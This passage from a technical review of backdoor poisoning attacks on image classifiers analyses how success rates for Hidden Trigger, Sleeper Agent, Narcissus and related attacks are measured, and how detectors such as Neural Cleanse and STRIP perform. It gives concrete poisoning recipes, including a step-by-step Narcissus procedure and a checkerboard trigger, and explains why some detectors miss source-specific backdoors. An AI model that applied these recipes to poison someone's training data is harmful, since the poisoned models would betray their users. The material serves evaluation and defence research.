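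These poisons had false labels and contained the trigger, so the rates for Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent may differ. But the attack was not aimed at the other eight classes, and a test on automobiles alone would have missed the effect.

### Errors that are not successes

If an attacker wants patched dogs classified as "cat", a patched dog classified as "frog" is an error but not a success. The drop in accuracy on patched pictures can therefore overstate an attack's success. Souri and colleagues report both accuracy and success for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The patched source-class pictures that were classified neither correctly nor as the target must have been assigned to one of the other eight classes.

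| Poisons | Classified correctly | Classified as the target | Classified as another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.04% | 24.71% | 14.25% |
| 100 | 40.07% | 49.76% | 10.17% |
| 250 | 22.77% | 72.48% | 4.75% |
| 400 | 15.88% | 81.44% | 2.68% |
| 500 | 12.96% | 85.27% | 1.77% |

With 50 poisons, the network misclassifies 39% of patched pictures, but in more than a third of these errors it picks a class other than the attacker's target. The same network misclassifies only 7% of source-class pictures without the patch. The patch therefore causes some of these off-target errors, perhaps because it covers part of the object or because the backdoor lowers the score of the correct class without raising the target's score enough to make it the highest.

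With 500 poisons, the pattern is reversed. The network misclassifies 8.5% of source-class pictures without the patch, but only 1.77% of patched pictures end up in a wrong class other than the target. The patch probably moves most of the already misclassified pictures to the target class, so they count towards the 85.27% attack success rate even though the attacker didn't need a backdoor to make the network misclassify them.

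In a test with two classes, every error on a source-class picture counts as a success. The main Hidden Trigger experiments use two classes, so their success rates are hard to compare with those from classifiers with more classes. If poisoning only made a network guess at random on patched pictures, the success rate would be 50% with two classes, 10% with ten and 0.1% with 1,000. A rate of 56.3% is therefore much weaker evidence of control over the network's answer with two classes than with 20.

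Saha and colleagues' success rate with 400 poisons fell from 78.6% with two classes to 69.3% with 20. The extra wrong answers may partly explain the drop, although the poisons also made up a smaller share of the target class in the larger test. The 20-class networks were also less accurate to begin with, classifying only 84.3% of unpatched source-class pictures correctly, so some of the successes may again be pictures that they would have misclassified without the patch.

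### Successes without a backdoor

A network trained on clean data also puts some patched pictures in the target class. Dey and Islam measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, a rate they call the "clean-label floor". It was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats, which look much more alike. A defence that lowers the success rate to 6% has therefore removed the whole effect of the backdoor for dogs and cats, but not for trucks and deer.

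The simplest correction is to test a clean network on the same triggered pictures and subtract its rate, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* instead counts a success only if the network classifies the picture correctly without the trigger. This excludes pictures that the network misclassifies anyway, but not those that the trigger would cause it to misclassify even without poisoning. In one of that paper's tests, where the trigger was a small image such as a copyright sign, clean networks still classified 2.0% to 2.4% of birds as dogs under this stricter count.

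The clean rate matters most when an attack is weak. *Incompatibility Clustering* also repeats Sleeper Agent, using the original code to make 24 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. With Sleeper Agent's own training settings, the average success rate on a ResNet-32 was 49.1%. When the researchers trained the same architecture on the same data with their own settings, it fell to 4.5%, a drop they attribute to the settings. Networks trained with those settings on clean data reached 3.0%, and the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. Souri's team describe the success rate on their own clean network as almost zero, so the clean rate varies between experiments as well as between classes.

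A large patch can raise the attack success rate by hiding the object. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 38% with a patch of 25 × 25 pixels to 44% with 30 × 30 and 50.5% with 45 × 45. The largest patch covers 4% of the picture. It gives the network a stronger signal to learn, and it also hides more of the object. On CIFAR-10, Saha and colleagues kept the 8 × 8 patch in one corner because it might cover the object completely in a random position.

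A patch that hides the object can raise the attack success rate even without poisoning, and how much depends on the number of classes. If a patch makes a coffeepot unrecognisable, a network whose only classes are coffeepot and deerhound may well output "deerhound". A network with 1,000 classes has many other possible wrong outputs and will rarely output the target by accident. Saha's team found the highest success rate, 88.2%, with a 60 × 60 patch in the two-class test, where this problem is most serious. They report a clean network's accuracy on patched pictures only for the 30 × 30 patch, so it is unclear how much of the 88.2% is due to the poisons.

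### Variation between class pairs

In the 24 Sleeper Agent runs with random patches, Souri and colleagues also drew a new pair of classes each time. The average success rate of 82.05% had a standard error of 5.80 points. A standard error describes the uncertainty of the average. To find how much single runs differ, we multiply it by the square root of the number of runs:

5.80 × √24 ≈ 28 points

Chance in the choice of test pictures explains only a small part of this standard deviation. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so if the true rate in a run were 82%, the measured rate would typically be off by √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000), or 1.2 points. The rest must come from differences between the runs, such as the classes, the patch and the random start of training. The patch probably contributes little, because the main test used one patch throughout and its standard error was almost the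 same, 5.90.

Since no run can exceed 100%, an average of 82% with such a wide spread means that a few runs must have had very low success rates. Twenty runs at 95% and four at 18%, for example, would have about the same average and spread. Souri and colleagues likewise report that success exceeded 95% in most trials but was low in some. They attribute much of the variation to the choice of classes, noting that some classes contain very large objects, which dominate the picture even with a patch on it. An attacker with one particular pair of classes in mind should therefore expect either nearly complete success or a much poorer result, rather than something close to the average.

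Success rates varied even more in the repeat of Sleeper Agent on ResNet-32. *Incompatibility Clustering* reports an average of 49.1% ± 38.3 over 24 runs and labels 38.3 a standard error, but the standard error of 24 rates between 0% and 100% can't exceed about 10 points. The 38.3 must be the standard deviation, which makes the standard error about 8 points. The gap between 49.1% and the original 85.27% is therefore too large to blame on an unlucky draw of classes, and the different architecture probably contributed.

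The success rate of dirty-label attacks also depends on the pair of source and target classes. The next table comes from *Incompatibility Clustering*, where the attacker put a small trigger on some CIFAR-10 pictures of the source class and relabelled them as the target class. Each rate is the median of three runs, measured only on source-class pictures.

| Source and target | 5% of source class poisoned | 10% | 20% |
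|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, bird | 17.2% | 42.6% | 79.8% |
| Automobile, cat | 1.4% | 11.1% | 55.7% |
| Bird, dog | 81.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Cat, dog | 72.9% | 86.6% | 89.3% |
| Cat, horse | 8.0% | 46.6% | 60.8% |
| Horse, deer | 76.2% | 87.8% | 92.9% |
| Ship, frog | 3.0% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Truck, bird | 75.4% | 83.0% | 41.2% |
| Average | 42.0% | 66.1% | 74.3% |

With 5% poisoned, the average attack success rate is 42%, but no class pair is close to that average. Four pairs are below 18% and four are above 72%, so whether a researcher judged the attack a success or a failure would depend on which group they tested. The triggers also varied, so the classes may not explain all of the difference. Noise seems to contribute too, since the rate for trucks and birds fell from 83.0% to 41.2% with more poisons.

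The choice of pairs can also change how attacks and networks compare. Souri's team rightly used the same random pairs for all three attacks when comparing Sleeper Agent with two older ones. In that comparison, Sleeper Agent reached 86.60% on VGG11 and 78.84% on ResNet-18, but in their main test it had reached 75.15% on VGG11 and 85.27% on ResNet-18. Both tests used the same budget and pixel limit, so which network looks easier to attack seems to depend on which pairs were drawn.

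The Hidden Trigger attack's averages were almost the same for random pairs, hand-picked pairs and dog breeds. The next table shows those two-class results converted to success rates, along with the clean networks' errors and the spread between pairs.

| Pairs | Poisoned network | Clean network | Difference | Spread between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.3% | 1.3% | 55.0 points | 15 points |
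| Picked by hand | 57.2% | 0.3% | 56.9 points | 13 points |
| Dog breeds | 58.1% | 5.3% | 52.8 points | 7 points |

The dog breeds have the highest success rate, but the lowest once we subtract the clean network's errors. Neither ranking means much, because the averages differ by about as much as their standard errors, which are 2 to 5 points if the spreads are standard deviations. Results vary widely between pairs in the same set, except perhaps among the dogs, which may be more alike in size and position in the picture.

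Ten pairs are also a small sample. CIFAR-10 has 90 possible ordered pairs, and the ten that Saha's team drew from these include three with birds as the source class and none with horses, ships or trucks. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue for random pairs and more trials. They also tested feature collision on airplanes and frogs, the pair its inventors had mostly used, and found 80% success compared with 92% for random pairs, so a fixed pair can make an attack look worse as well as better.

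Their method can't distinguish an attack that works on half the pictures of every pair from one that works on every picture of half the pairs. Each of their 100 trials tests a single patched picture, so both attacks would score about 50%, with the same standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. Readers can tell the two apart if researchers test many pictures in each run, as Souri's team did, and publish the results of each run.

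### What to report

Researchers who test a one-to-one attack could publish R(c) for every non-target class with almost no extra computation, because most of the computation goes into making the poisons and training the network. On CIFAR-10, each network would only have to classify 8,000 more patched pictures. The source-class rate would still measure whether the attacker's plan worked, and the other rates would replace the 9.5% to 98.4% range for the all-class rate with a single figure. Papers should report the rates separately as well as averaged, because an all-class rate of 50% could mean moderate success on every class or complete success on half of them.

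A report should also explain how the researchers chose the pairs and give the result for each one. Dey and Islam, for example, ranked all 90 CIFAR-10 pairs by how many labels an attacker could change without attracting notice, because their attack changes only labels. They stated that three of their four pairs ranked first, third and fourth, and that the other had no such labels. Readers can therefore see that the tests cover the extremes and provide little information about an average pair.

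Finally, each attack success rate needs a matching rate from a clean network trained with the same settings and tested on the same pictures with the same patch. One clean network can serve for every source-target pair on a dataset, since only the patched pictures and the target class change. Its rates should also cover all the classes, because even without an attack, a cat-like dog is much more likely than a truck to be classified as "cat".

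## Clean-label attacks that cover every class, and how their rates compare

Researchers often put Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent in the same table as clean-label attacks that work on images of any class. Such a table mixes success rates measured on one source class with rates measured across all classes, so ranking the attacks by these rates may give the wrong order. The best example is the comparison in the Narcissus paper, where the attack with the highest success rate isn't restricted to a source class.

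### How Narcissus works

Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent start from an arbitrary coloured patch. Zeng and colleagues argue that a network needs many poisons to connect such a patch with the target class, because the two have nothing to do with each other. Their own attack computes a trigger to suit the target class. If t is the target class, D_t a set of pictures of that class and f a surrogate network, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises

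Σ L(f(x + δ), t), summed over the pictures x in D_t, with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

The same pattern, δ, covers the whole of every picture. Adding it to a picture of a bird makes the surrogate more confident that the picture shows a bird, so δ is roughly a concentrated form of the features the network uses to recognise birds. Sleeper Agent's adversarial loss looks similar and also has t as the label, but it averages over patched pictures of the source class. Narcissus uses only pictures of the target class, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a source class.

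With "bird" as the target class on CIFAR-10, the attack goes like this:

1. Train the surrogate on public pictures of a similar kind that include none of the victim's classes. Zeng's team used Tiny-ImageNet.
2. Fine-tune the surrogate for five epochs on pictures of birds.
3. Compute δ in 1,000 gradient steps, with ε = 16.
4. Add δ to 25 randomly chosen pictures of birds and keep their labels.
5. Once the victim's model is in use, multiply δ by three and add it to any picture that the model should classify as a bird.

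Step 2 mainly saves time. Without it the success rate was still 85.88%, but the trigger took many more iterations to compute. The magnified trigger in step 5 changes pixels by up to 48 on the 255 scale. Zeng and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people check training pictures more carefully than the pictures a model receives in use, which often must be classified immediately.

In step 4, the attack puts the trigger into the training data. All 25 poisons therefore contain the same pattern, which the hidden-trigger methods were designed to avoid, but training on the trigger itself lets the attack work across classes. The pattern is the same on a bird as on a truck, so a response that the network learns from birds can carry over to trucks. With Hidden Trigger or Sleeper Agent, the network only sees pictures that imitate patched dogs, and the attacker doesn't control how far the effect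 extends to patched trucks.

When a patch is pasted on correctly labelled birds, a network can learn the birds' natural features instead of the patch. Narcissus avoids this problem because its trigger consists of such features, so a network that learns to recognise birds also learns to respond to the trigger.

### When a trigger carries over to other classes

In an all-to-one clean-label attack, the network never trains on a truck that carries the trigger and the label "bird". It is not obvious that training on triggered birds should affect triggered trucks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved that it does under three conditions:

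- The trigger looks much the same on pictures of the target class as on other pictures. A fixed pattern meets this condition perfectly.
- The trigger makes target-class pictures hard for a clean network to recognise, so that their natural features no longer account for the label.
- The trigger is a shortcut. Poisoning raises the network's probability for the target class by about the same amount whether the network receives the trigger alone or the trigger on top of a picture.

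If all three hold, the share of triggered pictures that the model fails to classify as the target class is at most a multiple of the training loss divided by α, the poisoned share of the target class, plus some smaller terms. Some of these terms shrink as the training set grows, and the others measure how far the trigger falls short of the conditions. The guarantee is weak when α is small. With 25 poisons among 5,000 birds, α is 0.005, so dividing by it multiplies the training loss by 200.

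The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Narcissus works even though its trigger makes birds easier to recognise, which is the opposite of the second condition. The theorem also assumes that the poisons contain the trigger, so it does not apply to Hidden Trigger or Sleeper Agent.

Yu and colleagues tested several kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the training set and limited the trigger to 16 both in training and in use.

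| Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One pattern of random noise | 12% |
| Noise computed for each picture to fool a clean network | 22% |
| Noise that makes a simple shortcut | 30% |
| One pattern that fools a clean network on most pictures | 51% |
| Noise that fools a clean network, with shortcut noise in one corner | 93% |

A fixed pattern is therefore not enough at this strength, although random noise reached 99% with the limit doubled to 32. The last row is the paper's own attack. Each of its two parts does poorly alone, which fits the theory, because noise tailored to each picture is not a shortcut and shortcut noise leaves the natural features visible.

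### Checkerboard

Narcissus needs a surrogate network and an optimisation run. Yang and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker can do without both. They look for a pattern that stands out as much as possible from the ways in which ordinary pictures differ from each other. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixel values in clean pictures, the separation between clean and triggered pictures is proportional to

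δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

A change counts for more in this formula if ordinary pictures seldom vary in that direction. The attacker does not know Σ, so Yang's team replace it with a general fact about photographs, which is that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. If gᵢ is the trigger's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1, the task is then to maximise

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels, the second over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A pair of neighbours contributes at most 4 to the first sum, when one is 1 and the other is −1. A checkerboard reaches this maximum for every pair at once, and every gᵢ² is also at its maximum of 1, so no other pattern can do better except the same checkerboard with its signs reversed.

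This proves that the checkerboard stands out most under these assumptions, but not that a network will learn it. To test whether a network does, they added different patterns to 20 CIFAR-10 pictures of the target class, with changes of at most 10.

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard with squares of 2 × 2 pixels | 33.93% |
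| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

The checkerboard did best, as predicted. But the formula gives horizontal and vertical stripes the same score on a square picture, and their success rates differ by 26 percentage points, so it explains only part of what makes a trigger easy to learn.

A single poisoned picture gave a success rate of 74.41%. Across all ten target classes, 20 poisons gave an average of 93.04%, while clean networks assigned at most 5.20% of pictures with the checkerboard to the target class. Larger pictures need far more poisons. With 100 ImageNet classes, the attack reached 83.76% with 520 poisons (40% of the target class) and 59.23% with 460. The attack was also less successful on a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where 20 poisons gave 35.77%.

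Yang and colleagues compute the success rate separately for each non-target class and then take the mean, which is the strict form of the all-class rate. With an average of 95.72% over nine classes, the trigger must work on at least 61% of the pictures in any one class, even if it works on every picture in the other eight.

### One target or every target

An all-to-one attack has a single target class. If that class is bird, the trigger can make the model label a truck as a bird but not as a ship. *FFCBA* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a clean-label attack in which every class can be a target. The attacker has a different kind of trigger for each class and picks one when the model is in use, so the same truck can be labelled as a bird, a cat or a ship. The result depends only on the trigger, whereas in an all-to-all attack it depends on the picture's true class.

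FFCBA produces its triggers with an autoencoder, a network that here takes a picture and the name of a class and returns faint noise. The attacker can train it in two ways. In the quicker version, the attacker overlays each picture of, for example, a cat with fine detail from other pictures until a surrogate classifier has trouble recognising the cat. The autoencoder then learns to make noise that moves the picture's features back to the centre of the cat class. To do this, the noise must carry stronger cat features than the overlay and the picture itself. The other version first trains the noise to move pictures of other classes into the cat class, and then refines it on cats. This second version works better when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture.

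To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds cat noise to some cat images, ship noise to some ship images and so on, and leaves all the labels correct. After training, adding cat noise to a ship image makes the model classify it as a cat.

Yin and colleagues also extended two all-to-one attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT, to many targets by computing a separate trigger for each target from a different random seed. Yang and colleagues class COMBAT with the attacks that optimise a trigger generator jointly with other components. The extended versions had average success rates of only 11.13% for Narcissus and 15.3% for COMBAT. Yin's team attribute these low rates to the noise triggers for different classes being too similar for the network to tell apart. An attack that covers every source class can therefore still be hard to extend to more than one target.

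### The comparison at 25 poisons

Zeng and colleagues compared Narcissus with earlier attacks on three datasets, using ResNet-18 and very small poisoning budgets. One of the datasets, PubFig, contains photographs of 83 public figures. The earlier attacks included the label-consistent attack, which Turner's team designed as an improvement on the pasted patch.

| Attack | Test pictures | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | PubFig, 3 poisons | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisons |
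|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Trigger | source class | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Sleeper Agent | source class | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| Label-consistent | all non-target classes | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Narcissus | all non-target classes | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |

These figures come from the 2022 version of the paper. In the abstract of the November 2023 version, Zeng and colleagues describe the smallest budgets in nearly the same words, as less than 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. They are more explicit there that the attacker needs public pictures from outside the victim's data as well as pictures of the target class.

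The paper discloses the mismatch by marking the two source-class rates with a symbol and explaining why they differ. On CIFAR-10, the reported rates are still enough to show that Narcissus outperforms both hidden-trigger attacks. If Sleeper Agent's trigger had worked on every picture in the eight classes that the test left out, its all-class rate would be (6% + 8 × 100%) / 9, or 89.6%, which is still below Narcissus's 97.36%. Narcissus's all-class rate also means that it worked on at least 76% of the pictures in every class, including Sleeper Agent's source class, where Sleeper Agent's rate was 6%.

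Narcissus is also clearly ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. Sleeper Agent reaches 4% there on the class it was built for, so it is very unlikely to reach more than 85% on classes that its poisons do not imitate, although the same calculation with 200 classes gives an upper bound of 99.5% for its all-class rate.

The order of the three weak attacks is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent's 6.00% is compatible with an all-class rate anywhere from 0.7% to 89.6%, which could be above or below the label-consistent attack's 3.21%. That 3.21% is an average over nine classes, and could include a rate of up to 29% on a single class. If that class had been the source, the label-consistent attack would have had a much higher rate than Sleeper Agent.

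The rates for Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent can at least be compared directly, but they differ by only 1.13 points, and the choice of test pictures alone would shift each rate by about 0.7 points in a single run. Ordinary mistakes could also account for much of both rates. Dey and Islam found that clean networks classify 6.1% of dogs as cats. The table gives only one clean-network rate for each dataset (0.44% on CIFAR-10), although the attacks use different triggers and test classes.

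Zeng and colleagues give 3.21% as the highest rate that any other clean-label attack achieved on CIFAR-10, and 1.72% on Tiny-ImageNet. Both figures are for the label-consistent attack, and Sleeper Agent's rates are higher. The statements are correct only for all-to-one attacks, as is the paper's claim that Narcissus is 50 times as effective on Tiny-ImageNet as the best earlier result. Zeng and colleagues could have avoided this problem by also scoring the all-to-one attacks on the source class alone, which their test images already included.

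### From 85% to 6%

Sleeper Agent's success rate on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is 85.27% in its own paper and 6.00% in the Narcissus paper. Both rates cover only the source class, so the restriction to one source class does not explain the difference.

Most of the 79-point gap comes from the difference in poison budget. Souri and colleagues used 500 poisons, or 10% of the target class, while Zeng's team used 25, or 0.5%. With 50 poisons, the smallest budget in the original Sleeper Agent paper, the attack's success rate was 24.71%. When Souri later ran Sleeper Agent with 25 poisons, as the baseline for guided diffusion poisoning, it reached 13.44%. The cut from 500 poisons to 25 therefore accounts for about 72 points of the gap.

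The remaining 7 points could have several causes. Souri and colleagues drew source and target classes at random, whereas Zeng and colleagues always targeted "bird" and averaged only three repeats. Sleeper Agent's results vary widely between class pairs. In the Sleeper Agent paper, the standard error of the average at 50 poisons was 4.10 points. If that average rests on 24 runs, as in the paper's test with random patches, the standard deviation across runs is about 20 points, and an average over three random pairs could easily be off by 12.

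Zeng's team also trained its victim model for 200 epochs, compared with 80 in the Sleeper Agent paper, and reached 95.59% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with about 92%. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the result, since changes in training helped Sleeper Agent slightly in tests by He and colleagues but nearly disabled it in *Incompatibility Clustering*.

The Narcissus table shows only that Sleeper Agent does not work with 25 poisons, a budget for which Souri and colleagues never proposed it.

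### Sleeper Agent's own comparison

Souri and colleagues avoided the mismatch when they compared their attack with two older methods. They gave all three attacks the same class pairs, a budget of 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16, then trained networks from scratch and tested each on 1,000 patched pictures of the source class.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
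| Sleeper Agent | 78.84% | 75.96% | 86.60% | 80.47% |
| Hidden Trigger | 3.50% | 3.76% | 5.02% | 4.09% |
| Label-consistent | 2.78% | 3.50% | 4.70% | 3.66% |

Every number in this table measures the same thing, so the large gap between Sleeper Agent and the others is solid evidence about attacks on one source class with this budget. Hidden Trigger and the label-consistent attack are too close to rank, and both were at a disadvantage. Saha and colleagues designed Hidden Trigger for victims who fine-tune a known network. The label-consistent attack normally pastes a visible trigger on its poisons, and Souri's team had to make that trigger almost transparent to stay within the pixel limit.

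The test also doesn't count the label-consistent attack's success on other classes. That hardly matters at a success rate of 3.66%, but it would matter for a stronger all-to-one attack. One that succeeded on 75% of pictures in every class would rank below Sleeper Agent's 80.47% in this test, although an attacker who wanted the trigger to work on any picture would probably prefer the all-to-one attack.

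On ResNet-18, Hidden Trigger scored 3.50% with 500 poisons in one comparison and 4.87% with 25 in the other. If the poisons had any real effect on a network trained from scratch, 20 times as many should have raised the rate. Both figures are probably little more than the network's ordinary errors on patched pictures.

### How later papers report the two attacks

In their 2024 paper on guided diffusion, Souri, Bansal and colleagues include the restriction to one source class in their threat model and measure success on that class. Yin and colleagues mention neither Hidden-trigger nor Sleeper Agent in their review of earlier clean-label attacks.

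Yang and colleagues compare the attacks most carefully. They leave Hidden Trigger out of their experiments and list Sleeper Agent under a separate heading for attacks with a different scope, explaining that they measured it only on automobiles, with "airplane" as the target. With 20 poisons and a pixel limit of 10, its success rate was 0.70%. Other settings matter too, even between attacks that cover the same classes. In the same test, Narcissus fell to 0.53% without its threefold magnification, while COMBAT reached 6.08%. Making the triggers 1.5 times as strong at test time raised COMBAT to 23.17% but Narcissus only to 0.97%.

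Yu and colleagues drop the restriction to one source class. They compare Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent with all-to-one attacks, describe both without mentioning a source class, and define success for images in general. All their attacks use 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In the first column below, the trigger changes each pixel value by at most 16, both in training and at test time. In the second, each attack uses its original trigger strength.

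| Attack | Trigger limited to 16 | Original settings |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 23% | 96% |
| Narcissus | 50% | 92% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61% | 71% |
| Hidden Trigger | 75% | 95% |
| Attack of Yu and colleagues | 93% | 93% |

Sleeper Agent is ahead of Narcissus in the first column and behind it in the second, so the ranking depends on how visible a trigger may be at test time. Hidden Trigger's figures are the strangest, because its rate of 75% with a faint trigger is far above what other experiments found. Souri and colleagues measured 3.50% with the same network, budget and pixel limit on the poisons, and Schwarzschild's benchmark also showed that the attack fails on networks trained from scratch. The experiments must have differed in some important way, such as how the victim model was trained.

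The meaning of the 75% also depends on which pictures Yu and colleagues tested. They write, in discussing defences, that the lowest possible success rate is about 10%, because 10% of the pictures already belong to the target class. That is true only if the test includes all ten classes. If they tested Hidden Trigger on all ten, its trigger worked on roughly 72% of pictures from the other nine classes, which would be the strongest evidence yet against the restriction. If they tested it on one source class, the table mixes two kinds of rate without a warning.

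The same doubt affects a second table by Yang and colleagues, which compares attacks at 500 poisons. It gives Sleeper Agent 61.3% and states that the rate covers the source class only. Five attacks appear both in this table and in the first column of Yu and colleagues, and all five rates agree to the nearest percentage point:

| Attack | Yu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 23% | 23.12% |
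| Narcissus | 50% | 50.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61% | 61.3% |
| Invisible Poison | 73% | 73.1% |
| Attack of Yu and colleagues | 93% | 93.1% |

Results for these attacks vary so much that independent experiments would be unlikely to agree this closely. The two sets of figures therefore probably have a common origin and should count as one measurement. In that case, the two papers describe the same Sleeper Agent result differently. If the 61% covers all ten classes, the trigger worked on about 57% of non-target images. If it covers only the source class, the rate across all nine non-target classes could be anywhere from 7% to 96%.

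## What a single source class means for defences

A defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the classes involved, so a detector has to rely on something backdoors have in common. Two well-known detectors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, rely on the trigger working on pictures of every class. Two others, spectral signatures and activation clustering, rely on poisons having unusual features, however many classes the trigger affects. All four have had trouble with Hidden Trigger or Sleeper Agent, but the single source class explains only part of this.

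### How the detectors work

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, examines a network after training. For each class, it computes the smallest patch that makes the network assign pictures of all other classes to that class. If the network has a backdoor, a patch no larger than the trigger is enough for the target class, while the other classes usually need a much larger one. The method flags a class if its patch is abnormally small, with an anomaly score above 2.

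If the trigger works only on dogs, there may be no small patch that turns every picture into a "cat". Wang, Yao and colleagues recognised this and searched for a separate patch for each pair of source and target classes. They found a one-to-one backdoor in a network for handwritten digits, but this method takes far more computation because the number of searches rises from 10 to 90 for CIFAR-10, and from 1,000 to 999,000 for ImageNet.

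*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each picture that a network receives in use. It blends the picture with randomly chosen ones and has the network classify every blend. When an ordinary handwritten 8 is blended with other digits, the network's answers vary, but when the 8 carries the trigger, the network gives the attacker's digit nearly every time. STRIP measures this variety as entropy and rejects pictures whose entropy is too low. With the threshold set to reject 1% of ordinary pictures, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

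When STRIP blends a picture of a patched dog with one of a truck, the patch remains but the result looks less like a dog, so a trigger that works only on dogs may stop working. Gao's team built a CIFAR-10 backdoor with seven source classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. The team concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers, although prediction entropies for clean and triggered pictures still differed somewhat.

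The other two detectors examine the training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and collect the features R(x) of all pictures with the same label. If R̄ is their average and v is the direction in which they vary most, each picture gets the outlier score

((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The victim discards the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues prove that this separates poisons from clean pictures if

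‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / α

where the two μ are the average features of each group, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and α is the poisoned share of the class. With 10% of the class poisoned, the averages must be √60, or about 7.7, standard deviations apart. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work with a smaller gap.

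Activation clustering divides the pictures of each class into two groups by their features and checks how cleanly the groups separate. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering (2018)* explains that a network recognises ordinary target-class pictures by the features of that class, but recognises poisons by the features of the source class together with the trigger. This reasoning can apply to an attack with only one source class.

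Tran's team tested spectral signatures on attacks with one source class. In one attack, the poisons were airplanes with a coloured pixel and the false label "bird". Adding them raised the largest singular value of the bird features, a measure of their spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613. After the victim removed the outliers and retrained, the backdoor's success rate was usually close to that of a clean network, so taking the poisons from one class was not enough to defeat the defence. But the tests used only triggered pictures of the source class, so they do not show whether the trigger also worked on other classes.

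### Visible triggers that work on one class

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied backdoors with visible triggers and false labels, so their results show the effect of the source class without a hidden trigger. When they pasted a trigger on 200 traffic signs of one class and falsely labelled them as the target class, the network assigned 99.6% of triggered signs from that source class to the target, but also 54.6% of triggered signs across all classes. The share across all classes was 67.1% with 2,000 poisons from the same source class and 95.8% with 2,000 poisons from ten classes.

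To make the trigger specific to one class, Tang's team also needed what they call cover images, which are pictures of other classes that contain the trigger but have correct labels. These teach the network not to respond to the trigger alone. When cover images made up 1% of the training set and poisons 2%, the trigger worked on 98.0% of source-class signs and 4.7% of signs outside that class.

Tang and colleagues then compared detectors on ordinary and source-specific backdoors. The table gives each detector's false alarm rate when it is set to catch 95% of the backdoors or triggered pictures. STRIP checks individual pictures, while the other three check whole classes.

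| Detector | Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | Traffic signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse is no better than guessing on source-specific backdoors, because a detector that raised an alarm at random in 95% of cases would have a false alarm rate of 95%. The trigger was always visible in the training data, so hiding it cannot explain the failure.

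STRIP does better on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs. Tang and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 having 10 classes instead of 43, so a randomly chosen picture is more likely to come from the source class, and blending it in keeps the features that the trigger needs. Activation clustering fails because a source-specific backdoor makes the network combine the trigger with the picture's other features, and in their plots the features of the poisons mix with those of the target class. They write that spectral signatures fail in the same way, but don't report the results.

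The last row is their own detector, SCAn, which compares classes with each other. It treats a picture's features as the sum of an identity shared by its class and a variation, such as lighting or pose, that follows the same distribution in every class. SCAn estimates this variation from a small set of clean pictures, then tests whether the features of each class fit one identity or two. A class of speed-limit signs that also contains mislabelled stop signs should fit two. But hidden-trigger poisons are real pictures of the target class, so they may not form a second identity. Tang's team did not test such an attack.

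More recent results also show how much some defences depend on the trigger having the same effect on every class. Wang and colleagues tested six defences in a 2026 study of all-to-X attacks, again with a visible patch and false labels. With one target class, every defence cut the success rate from 97.4% to 12.1% or less. When each of the ten classes had its own target, Neural Cleanse left it at 86.4%. In that setting each target has only one source class, so no small patch sends all pictures to the same class. Only fine-pruning still brought the rate below 20%, to 5.8%. The study did not include Hidden Trigger or Sleeper Agent.

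### Hidden Trigger and spectral signatures

Saha and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defence on their ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. They specified which class was poisoned and used the defence to remove the 135 pictures with the highest outlier scores.

| Pairs | Poisons removed | Clean pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 0 of 100 | 135 of 800 |
| One pair | 55 of 100 | 80 of 800 |
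| One pair | 8 of 100 | 127 of 800 |

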